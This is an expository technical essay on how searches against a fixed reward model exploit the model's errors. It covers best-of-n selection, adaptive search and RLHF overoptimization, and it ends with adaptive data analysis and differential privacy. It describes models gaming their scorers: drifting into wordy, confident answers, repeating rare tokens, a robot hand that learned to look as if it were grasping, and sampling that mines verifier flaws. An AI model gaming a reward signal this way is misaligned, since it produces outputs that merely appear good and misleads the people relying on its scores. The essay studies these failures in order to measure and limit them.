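# Adaptive search against a fixed reward model, and how far one scorer can be reused

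## Reward models, their errors, and two ways to search with them

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Companies that build large language models train reward models on human comparisons of responses, then use the scores in place of human judgement. They sometimes use the scores to pick the best of several responses from a language model. They also use them to train the language model itself to write higher-scoring responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

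A reward model's scores contain errors, so a search for high scores will find some responses that are good and others that the model overrates, and we can't tell which are which from the score alone. A practical question is whether a search that learns from each score finds overrated responses faster than one that draws many independent samples and keeps the best.

### From comparisons to a score

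Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, because comparing is often easier and more reliable than grading. To turn these verdicts into scores, developers assume that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the gap between their qualities:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

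This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scorer's parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one.

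The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparison data can never determine the absolute level of the score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measuring device.

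In practice, developers build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with a small component that outputs one number. Sizes vary widely. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from a language model with 72 billion parameters. *OR Else* (2026) describes one with about a million trainable parameters on top of a frozen one-billion-parameter model. It was trained on 8,000 preference pairs and ranked only 60–61% of them correctly, where chance is 50%. The experimenters then froze it and reused it for every later run.

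Reward models are normally frozen, mostly because of cost. A search can use thousands or millions of scores, more than anyone could pay people to supply. Freezing also keeps the target fixed while the language model changes. Some developers occasionally retrain the reward model on new comparisons, but it stays fixed in between. A fixed reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so it repeats errors that a person might correct when grading the response again.

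### Where the errors come from

Write $r^*$ for the true reward, the quality that the scorer should measure, and $\hat r$ for the proxy score it returns. Then

$$\hat r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

where $e$ is the scorer error, positive when the scorer overrates the response. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define the error the same way. Since the zero of the scale is arbitrary, the equation makes sense only after someone has lined up the two scales, for instance by setting the starting model's average to zero on both.

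A small average error doesn't make a reward model reliable for choosing the best response. If a thousand responses have equal true quality and their errors average to zero, the response with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error. Liu and colleagues make the general point that the error that matters is the one on the response optimization selects, and a scorer can be badly wrong there even if it is accurate across the comparisons people made.

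Some of the error comes from having too few human labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds this part of the error separately, for comparisons drawn independently from the same distribution the scorer will later face. The clearest measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They replaced the human annotators with a large "gold" reward model and treated its labels as the truth, which let them generate labels cheaply and check every result. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four training passes over the same comparisons made no difference, while a single pass over four times as many helped substantially.

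Bad labels can bias a reward model's scores in a consistent direction, not just add random noise. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on data after randomly swapping some of the preferred and rejected responses. With half the labels swapped, the labels carry no information about which response is better, yet scores still tended to rise with response length. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. A search can exploit this correlation by favoring longer responses.

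Having too few prompts causes a different kind of mistake. Every individual score might be exact, and a developer could still misjudge a language model by averaging over a handful of prompts that happened to suit it. Tang and colleagues separate the two layers of chance. For rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, and leaving aside any penalty term, the measured average differs from the long-run average by at most

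$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Put in 100 prompts with 16 responses each, at 95% confidence, and the terms are 0.148 and 0.037. Spend the same 1,600 responses on 1,600 different prompts and both terms are 0.037. More responses per prompt shrink only the smaller term. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar result for tasks where a program checks the answers: the prompt part governs the bound. Tang and colleagues' simple formula also has a condition that is easy to overlook. It holds for a language model that somebody fixed before looking at those prompts.

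More data fixes both of these shortages, but not systematic bias, where the labels err in one direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common cases, including annotators who think longer answers are more helpful and annotators who prefer a fluent wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a case of slight bias, in which the raters' condition moves the preference between two responses from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a gap of 0.12 points where there should be none, and ten times as many labels from the same raters would only measure the 53% more precisely. Labels can also fail entirely to capture what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiments exclude this problem because the gold scorer is correct by definition.

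A scorer can also be wrong about responses unlike its training data, and more data of the same kind will not remove this error. Suppose that longer answers were always better among the responses that annotators saw. The scorer learns to reward length, and keeps rewarding it in answers far longer than any in the data. Tang and colleagues show that the average scorer error on a language model's responses is at most $C\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the mean squared error on the training distribution and $C$ measures how far the language model has moved away from that distribution. $C$ equals 1 if the model has not moved. If it now writes only the sort of response that used to make up a ninth of its output, $C$ is 3, so when $\sqrt{L}$ is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.3 and may be much lower. More labels on the old responses can lower $L$, and labels on the new responses can lower $C$.

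### Independent sampling and adaptive search

Independent sampling generates all the candidates before scoring any of them, and uses the scores only to choose among them. The version for language models is best-of-n, which draws $n$ independent responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

In adaptive search, earlier scores affect which responses are generated next. Reinforcement learning is adaptive because the scores on one batch of responses change the model that writes the next batch. A program that edits a promising response and keeps each edit that raises the score is also doing adaptive search.

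*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) measures the degree of adaptivity by counting rounds of queries. A query here is one request for a score or, in data analysis, for an average over a dataset. There is one round if the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, and there are as many rounds as queries if every query may depend on all earlier answers. This count misses some adaptivity, because a search that fixes all its queries in advance is still adaptive if it assembles its final output from the answers.

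The standard demonstration is the attack on a competition leaderboard in Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015). The contestant must guess a hidden list of zeros and ones, and the leaderboard reports how well each submission matches part of it. The contestant submits many random lists, all of which could have been written before the first score came back. They then discard the lists that scored worse than chance and combine the rest by majority vote at each position. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 labels. The combined entry scored well on those 4,000 but no better than guessing on the other 8,000. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt's *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes a refined version of this attack as adaptive "in the relatively weak sense", because only the last step depends on the scores.

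Best-of-n also uses the scores to choose its answer, but it can return only one of $n$ responses that already existed. The majority vote returns a list that nobody had submitted. With $k$ submissions to keep or discard, there are up to $2^k$ possible combinations, which gives far more opportunity to fit chance patterns in the hidden labels. The same thing can happen with a reward model. Suppose a developer scores 200 responses drawn in advance, notes which openings and phrases go with high scores, and builds a final response out of them. This search is adaptive because the final response depends on the scores, even though none of the 200 queries depended on another.

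### Overoptimization and three yardsticks

Overoptimization occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples: language models that drift into wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the scorer rewards them. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model has improved at the thing being scored, but the score was the wrong measure.

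A reward model that one search queries thousands of times resembles a test set that analysts keep reusing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that adaptive reuse can easily produce results that fit only the test set. But the theorems about test sets concern the luck of a finite sample, so they may not apply to a scorer whose errors include bias.

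Answering that requires a measure of how far a search has gone. The usual one is KL divergence, which compares the optimized distribution of responses $\pi$ with the starting one $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is measured here in nats. If a model is restricted to outputs that together had a probability of one ninth, and their relative probabilities stay the same, its KL divergence from the original model is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 nats. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the language model near its starting point.

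The harm to measure is the increase in scorer error, which is the average of $e$ over the responses a search returns minus its average over the starting model's responses. One can divide this increase by the number of queries, the nats of KL divergence, or the rise in the proxy score. The choice of divisor can change which search looks more harmful, as two invented searches show.

| | Queries | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in proxy score | Scorer error gained |
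|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 1,000 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive search | 200 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The adaptive search accumulates error five times as fast as the other search per query, but less than a third as fast per nat. Both searches accumulate error at the same rate per unit of proxy score, and a third of each search's apparent improvement is false.

The three measures suit different purposes. The number of queries matters to anyone who limits access to a scorer, but it must be counted carefully, because best-of-n needs $n$ scores for every new prompt, while reinforcement learning queries the scorer only during training. KL divergence is convenient because developers already track it, but Gao and colleagues judged it unfit for comparing different methods. A language model can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, which raises KL divergence without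 any gain, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding few nats. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize, but the two methods looked much more similar when plotted against the proxy score. Whether adaptive search exploits a scorer's errors "faster" therefore depends on which of the three measures one divides by.

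## Picking the best of many independent samples

Best-of-n is the simplest search against a fixed reward model, so it serves as the baseline for judging adaptive search. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, and nothing learned on one prompt carries over to the next.

Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's output that scores lower than a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of $n$ draws falls below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. This density never exceeds $n$, so best-of-100 can make a response at most 100 times as likely. A response that the starting model writes once in a billion tries therefore has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being selected. A search that edits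 responses or retrains the model does not have this limit.

### How far the output moves

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for a winner,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The derivation treats $u$ as continuous, so the formula is exact only if no two responses tie and each has a negligible probability. Many papers used it as if it always held. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound for a model with finitely many responses. If the most likely response has probability $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. If $\delta$ is one in a billion and $n$ is 1,000, the overshoot is at most about 0.002 nats.

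The formula can greatly overestimate the KL divergence for short answers. If a model has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, best-of-n soon returns the higher-scoring one almost every time. The KL divergence then levels off at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. Beirami and colleagues found a large gap between the formula and the actual divergence at about 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Comparisons that used the formula to plot best-of-n against reinforcement learning, including the one by Gao and colleagues, could therefore have made best-of-n look worse than it was, but not better.

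| n | KL formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 99.99% |

Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds about 2.3 nats. The win rate is the chance that the selected sample outscores a fresh draw from the starting model. It can't exceed $n/(n+1)$, because the fresh draw is as likely as any of the others to be the best of all $n+1$. These scores come from the reward model, so a win rate of 99% is compatible with no improvement in true reward.

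### How the winner's error grows

Suppose first that all $n$ responses are equally good, so the one with the largest scoring error is selected. Suppose also that the scorer's errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The chance that an error exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about $ne^{-t^2/2}$ errors exceed that level. This number drops to one at $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the largest error is about $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

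The estimate is somewhat high at practical sample sizes because it ignores a factor that makes the Gaussian tail even thinner. It gives $3.0s$ at $n=100$ and $3.7s$ at $n=1{,}000$, where the true averages are $2.5s$ and $3.2s$. Either way, ten times as many samples add only about $0.7s$ to the largest error.

Real responses also differ in quality, and a high score can come from either source. Let true reward vary across responses with variance $a^2$, and let the errors have variance $s^2$ and be independent of it. Both are Gaussian with mean zero. The proxy score then has variance $a^2+s^2$, and its covariance with true reward is $a^2$. For Gaussian variables, the average of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

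$$\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid\hat r]=\frac{a^2}{a^2+s^2}\,\hat r,\qquad \mathbb{E}[e\mid\hat r]=\frac{s^2}{a^2+s^2}\,\hat r$$

Best-of-n selects only by score, so the same proportions apply to the winner. A share $a^2/(a^2+s^2)$ of the gain in proxy score is real, and the rest is scorer error.

If quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 and error has a standard deviation of 0.6, their variances are 0.64 and 0.36. The score then has a standard deviation of 1, and 36% of any gain in score comes from error.

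| n | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true reward | Scorer error gained | Error per nat of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.07 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.47 | 1.39 | 0.17 |

A perfect scorer would have gained 2.01 at $n=100$, so the scorer's errors removed a fifth of the possible improvement. True reward still rises with each row of the table. As $n$ grows, error gained per nat falls, error per query falls much faster, and error per unit of proxy score stays at 0.36. We can conclude that adaptivity made a method exploit the scorer faster only if its error rates exceed these.

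So independent Gaussian errors waste effort but never cause overoptimization in the sense of a falling true reward. True reward can fall if the errors are negatively correlated with it. If their covariance with true reward is $c$, the real share becomes $(a^2+c)/(a^2+s^2+2c)$, which is negative when $c$ is below $-a^2$. This requires the errors to vary more than true reward does. True reward can also fall if large errors are more common than a Gaussian allows.

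### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a family in which that chance falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$. The tail is like a Gaussian's when $\theta=2$ and heavy when $\theta<1$. The largest of $n$ errors drawn from such a distribution grows like $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 doubles $\ln n$, which raises the largest error by a factor of about 1.4 when $\theta=2$ and by a factor of 4 when $\theta=\tfrac12$.

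The faster growth matters mainly because it changes how much of a high score comes from error rather than quality. When a score is extremely high, either the response is extremely good or the error is extremely large, and under a heavy tail the large error is much more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a search that accepts any response scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average true reward returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. If the errors' tail instead thins out faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit. Best-of-$n$ is equivalent to a random mixture of such thresholds, which rise as $n$ grows, so both results also apply to it.

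Rare large errors can cause the same harm in a finite search. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the scorer is exact, except that it gives 10 extra points to one response in 1,000, regardless of quality. The average true gain rises from 1.5 at $n=10$ to 2.3 at $n=100$, then falls to 1.4 at $n=1{,}000$. It falls because 63% of searches at $n=1{,}000$ include an overrated response and return it. The average proxy score still rises, from 1.6 to 3.2 to 7.7.

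To check whether real scorers have light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly Gaussian. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly Gaussian, while the larger model's were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though samples of this size can't reveal an error that occurs once in a million responses. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result also depends on errors being independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

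### A loss that no selection method can avoid

The Gaussian calculation assumes that the error distribution is known. Developers can usually estimate only an average, such as the mean squared error on the starting model's own responses, written $\varepsilon^2$. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study what that average alone can guarantee. They measure regret, the average true reward of some better policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the search.

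The answer depends on how often the starting model $\pi_0$ already writes what the better policy would write. Their coverage coefficient is

$$C^*=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$C^*$ equals 1 if the two policies are the same, and a larger value means worse coverage. If the better policy keeps only the best 1% of the starting model's responses, in their original proportions, $C^*$ is 100.

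For any selection method, and any value of $C^*$ from 16 up to the largest the starting model allows, Huang and colleagues proved that there is a true reward and a scorer with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ for which

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable loss is 0.1 at $C^*=16$ and 0.25 at $C^*=100$. The loss is unavoidable because a scorer with a small average error can still be very wrong on a small share of responses. A scorer that is exact on 99% of responses and wrong by a full point on the other 1% has a mean squared error of 0.01, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the better policy's responses fall in that 1%, the scores are useless for finding them.

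The bound applies equally to adaptive search and independent sampling, because scores from $\hat r$ don't reveal where $\hat r$ differs from $r^*$, no matter how many a method requests or how cleverly it chooses them. However, the bound describes the worst case. A scorer with the same average error spread evenly over all responses would do far less harm.

### Why more samples can make things worse

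Best-of-n has a further weakness, which comes from using one number for two jobs. A larger $n$ makes it likelier that a good response is among the candidates, and it also makes it likelier that a badly overrated one is. Huang and colleagues bounded the regret by a sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$\frac{C^*}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n$$

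The second term follows from the cap on density. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a response by up to $n$, so it can return mostly responses from a fraction $1/n$ of the starting distribution, where the scorer can be wrong by $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ without exceeding its average error. With $C^*=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two terms sum to about 1.0 at $n=10$, 0.2 at $n=100$, 0.33 at $n=1{,}000$ and 1.0 at $n=10{,}000$. These figures show the shape of the bound and are not predictions for any particular system.

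Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where the regret grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, so the rising upper bound is not just the result of a loose proof. Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, point out that the win rate approaches 100% in the same cases. Careful tuning doesn't always solve the problem, because for every $n$ there is a case where best-of-n loses roughly $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, that is 0.01, ten times what the best possible method would lose if coverage is good. Huang and colleagues built a more cautious selection rule that reaches the optimum. Best-of-n can match it under a stricter condition, when the better policy makes no single response vastly more likely than the starting model does.

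Best-of-n did better in Huang and colleagues' experiments than their theory suggested. They drew 20,000 responses per prompt from several small language models and tested four scorers with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters on questions with checkable answers. With Phi-3-Mini as the starting model and $n=8{,}192$, the smallest scorer lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.6% compared with single draws. The two largest raised it by 12% and 13%. Across three tasks and four scorers, accuracy fell below the starting model's in only two of the twelve combinations, both with the smallest scorer. In some of the others, accuracy may have peaked at a smaller $n$, but it was still above the starting model's after thousands of samples. Huang and colleagues suspect that tasks with right-or-wrong answers meet the stricter coverage condition, and that best-of-n would do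 less well if whole proofs were graded.

A different way of measuring error gives a bound that doesn't grow with $n$. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, start from a softened version that picks among the $n$ candidates at random, favoring higher scores, and then let the preference for high scores become absolute. The resulting bound has one term that shrinks as $n$ grows and one that stays fixed:

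$$E\left(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}}+\sqrt{C_{r^*}}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the largest error on any response, and each $C$ is one divided by the starting model's probability of writing a top response, as judged by the scorer or by the true reward. This is consistent with the earlier result, because in Huang and colleagues' bad cases the typical error $\varepsilon$ is small but $E$ is large, and a large $n$ hurts by making the search more likely to find the responses with the largest errors.

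The bound is also weak. If the starting model writes each kind of top response once in 10,000 tries, both square roots are 100, and a largest error of only 0.01 gives a bound of 2 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A direct argument gives a tighter bound for very large $n$. If no score is off by more than $E$, the true quality of the highest-scoring response is within $2E$ of that of the best one. In Aminian and colleagues' experiment, which used a one-billion-parameter model and another language model as the judge of true quality, large $n$ reduced quality with the weaker of two scorers.

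### Whether a decline is inevitable

The main theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is that true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. Although the theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Having at most one turning point would make the best $n$ easy to find from a sample of responses with known true rewards.

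They state this for any bounded true reward, and that is too broad. Suppose that the average quality at percentile $u$ is $u-u^{10}+u^{1000}$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Since $u^k$ averages $n/(n+k)$ for the winner, best-of-n yields

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+10}+\frac{n}{n+1000}$$

This rises to 0.52 at $n=3$, falls to 0.17 at $n=100$ and rises again to 0.91 at $n=10{,}000$. The claim does hold if quality has at most one turning point when plotted against the proxy percentile. That may often be true, but a developer who sees true reward start to fall can't be certain that it will keep falling.

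Khalaf and colleagues tested the pattern on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. An established reward model served as the true reward, and they trained much smaller scorers on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. In others, the scorer conflicted with the true reward from the start, and taking a single response without selection worked best. In a separate simulation, they reversed the ranking among the top 5% of responses and left the other scores exact. By about 50 samples, an optimized softer rule gave 10% more true reward than best-of-n. One would expect the reversed ranking to matter at about that point, since 50 draws have a 92% chance of including a response from the top 5%.

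### Where selection bias enters

Some scorers return only pass or fail. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study such a verifier in mathematics, where developers draw $n$ solutions per problem and train the language model to prefer one that passes over one that fails. They argue that a large $n$ turns sampling into an "adversarial miner" of the verifier's flaws.

For a fixed problem, this isn't so. Let the model solve it with probability $\alpha$ on each draw, and let the verifier accept every correct solution and a fraction $\phi$ of the wrong ones. A solution that passes is wrong with probability

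$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\phi}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\phi}$$

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this expression does not contain $n$. The verifier does not distinguish between passing solutions, so choosing among sixteen is no riskier than choosing among two.

The bias comes from which problems end up in the training data. With $\phi=5\%$, a passing solution is wrong 5% of the time on an easy problem ($\alpha=50\%$) and 83% of the time on a hard one ($\alpha=1\%$). Two draws produce at least one pass on 77% of easy problems and 12% of hard ones, while sixteen draws do so on nearly all easy problems and 63% of hard ones. If a developer starts with equal numbers of both and keeps one passing solution for each problem that has any, going from two draws to sixteen raises the share of wrong solutions in the data from 15% to 35%, although the verifier is no worse on any problem.

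Human graders found this pattern in Rao and colleagues' data. Among passing solutions, 28% were wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. A test with corrupted labels fits the same account. Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "0" and measured how often sampling found a solution that matched the false answer. The rate was 4.3% with two draws and 28.1% with sixteen. A constant 2.2% chance per draw would give 4.3% and 29.6%, so repetition alone explains nearly all of the increase. Even so, after four rounds of training on the corrupted data, the model trained with sixteen draws scored 19.1%, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with two, apparently because the larger sample also supplied many more correct solutions.

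Unlike a pass-or-fail verifier, a scorer that gives grades lets the search keep selecting for higher scores. The error of a single draw is still independent of $n$, but the winner's error depends on $n$ because more draws push the winning score higher, where errors may be larger. With a pass-or-fail verifier, more draws on a fixed problem can only make a correct final answer more likely. On the hard problem above, the chance of returning a correct solution rises from 2% with two draws to 11% with sixteen, and the extra false passes replace answers that would have been wrong anyway.

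## How many adaptive questions a fixed holdout can answer

In best-of-n, the winner's error grows slowly with the number of samples. Errors can grow much faster when an analyst uses one fixed dataset to answer a series of questions and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Research on this problem, called adaptive data analysis, has produced exact results on how much adaptivity can increase error and how much of that increase a careful procedure can prevent.

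### The game

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) models adaptive analysis as a game between an analyst and a program called the mechanism. The mechanism holds $n$ data points drawn independently from an unknown population. The analyst, who can't see these points, chooses a function $q$ that gives every possible data point a number between 0 and 1, and asks for its average over the population. This request is called a statistical query. The mechanism returns an estimate, which the analyst can use to choose the next function, and the game continues for $k$ queries. The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, every estimate is within a tolerance $a$ of the true population average.

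Many ordinary questions take this form. To ask for a classifier's accuracy, for instance, the analyst sets $q$ to 1 on points the classifier labels correctly and 0 on the rest. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, note that almost all natural machine learning algorithms can be rewritten as a series of statistical queries. In the theory, the analyst may also be hostile, because a guarantee that holds against someone trying to overfit also holds for anyone who overfits by accident.

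The number of queries that a sample can support depends on how the analyst chooses them and how the mechanism answers. The formulas below follow from sample sizes in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Choice of queries | Reply | Queries supported | With n = 10,000 and a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | Plain average over the sample | $e^{na^2}$ | $e^{25}$, or 72 billion |
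| Adaptive | Plain average over the sample | $na^2$ | 25 |
| Adaptive | Average plus random noise | $(na^2)^2$ | 625 |

The last column is useful for comparing the cases, but its numbers are not safe limits for a holdout of 10,000 points. Each number could be wrong by a factor of ten or more because the formulas omit constants. In the first row the missing constant is in the exponent, so the error could be much larger.

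The first row comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If someone chooses $q$ before drawing the sample, the plain average misses the population average by more than $a$ with probability at most $2e^{-2na^2}$. For $k$ such functions, the probability that at least one reply misses by more than $a$ is at most $2ke^{-2na^2}$. In the example, this bound stays below 5% up to about $10^{20}$ queries.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to a function that the analyst chose after learning something about the sample. One remedy is to answer each query from points that no earlier answer has used. With 10,000 points and 95% confidence, the inequality then covers eight queries. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to $n$, as in the second row.

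Splitting works much better if the queries come in a few large batches. With two batches and 5,000 points for each, the same calculation covers 1.8 billion queries, because only the second batch depends on earlier replies. Dwork and colleagues have an efficient method for this case that doesn't require knowing where one batch ends and the next begins. It uses up data only when adaptivity has caused overfitting. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* recommends splitting for analyses with two rounds and adding noise for those with many.

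### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt's leaderboard attack shows why plain averages fail so early. Suppose fair coin flips determine the labels of 10,000 holdout points, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. The analyst writes 400 classifiers that guess at random and asks for the holdout accuracy of each. Their scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the best one gets about 51.5%. So far, every reply is well within a tolerance of five points from the true accuracy.

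The analyst then reverses the guesses of every classifier that scored below 50%. Blum and Hardt discarded these classifiers, but reversing them uses all 400 scores. The classifiers now average 50.4% on the holdout. The analyst then builds a classifier that follows the majority vote of the 400. On a typical holdout point, the expected number of correct votes is 201.6, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the majority is right about 56% of the time. The mechanism therefore returns 56% for the 401st query, although the classifier's true accuracy is still 50%.

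An advantage of 0.4 points becomes one of 6 points because the classifiers' mistakes are almost independent and largely cancel in the vote. For $k$ much smaller than $n$, the false gain is about

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The false gain of the best single guess grows only like $\sqrt{\ln k/(2n)}$, which is the slow growth familiar from best-of-n.

| Random guesses scored | Best single guess | Majority vote | True accuracy |
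|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51.0% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 51.7% | 65.5% | 50% |

The false gain reaches five points after about 250 queries, ten times the 25 in the earlier table. The growth rate is the same, but the formula leaves out constant factors, including this factor of ten.

Other attacks do more damage. Dwork and colleagues point out that an analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset from the plain averages of queries chosen in advance, using a number of queries proportional to $n$. The analyst can then ask about a function that equals 1 on the reconstructed points and 0 everywhere else. Its average is close to 1 over the sample but close to 0 over a large population.

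### Why noise helps

Suppose the mechanism adds random noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point to each reply. Replies to the first 400 queries are still very likely to be within five points of the truth. But the true scores differ from 50% by only about half a point, so the analyst often reverses the wrong classifiers. The majority vote scores 52.8% on the holdout instead of 56.3%.

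Noise of three points reduces this to 51.0%. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reports simulations in which noise of that relative size, $3/\sqrt n$, mostly neutralized the majority attack. But noise that hides the details of the sample also makes the replies less accurate, and at this level about one reply in ten would miss the truth by more than five points.

Stopping one attack proves little about others. The general guarantee comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Let $S$ and $S'$ be any two samples that differ in a single data point. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes $O$,

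$$P[M(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(S')\in O]+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0$, replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 5%. Adding noise to a plain average can achieve this because one record among 10,000 moves the average by at most 0.0001.

A private procedure can't overfit much. Suppose it examines the sample and outputs a function $q$. Now imagine swapping one sample point with a fresh point from the population before the procedure runs. The swap changes only one record, so it changes the probability of each possible $q$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Both points came from the same population, so after the swap the old sample point is a fresh point. On average, $q$ can therefore be higher on the sample than on the population by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, which is about $\varepsilon$.

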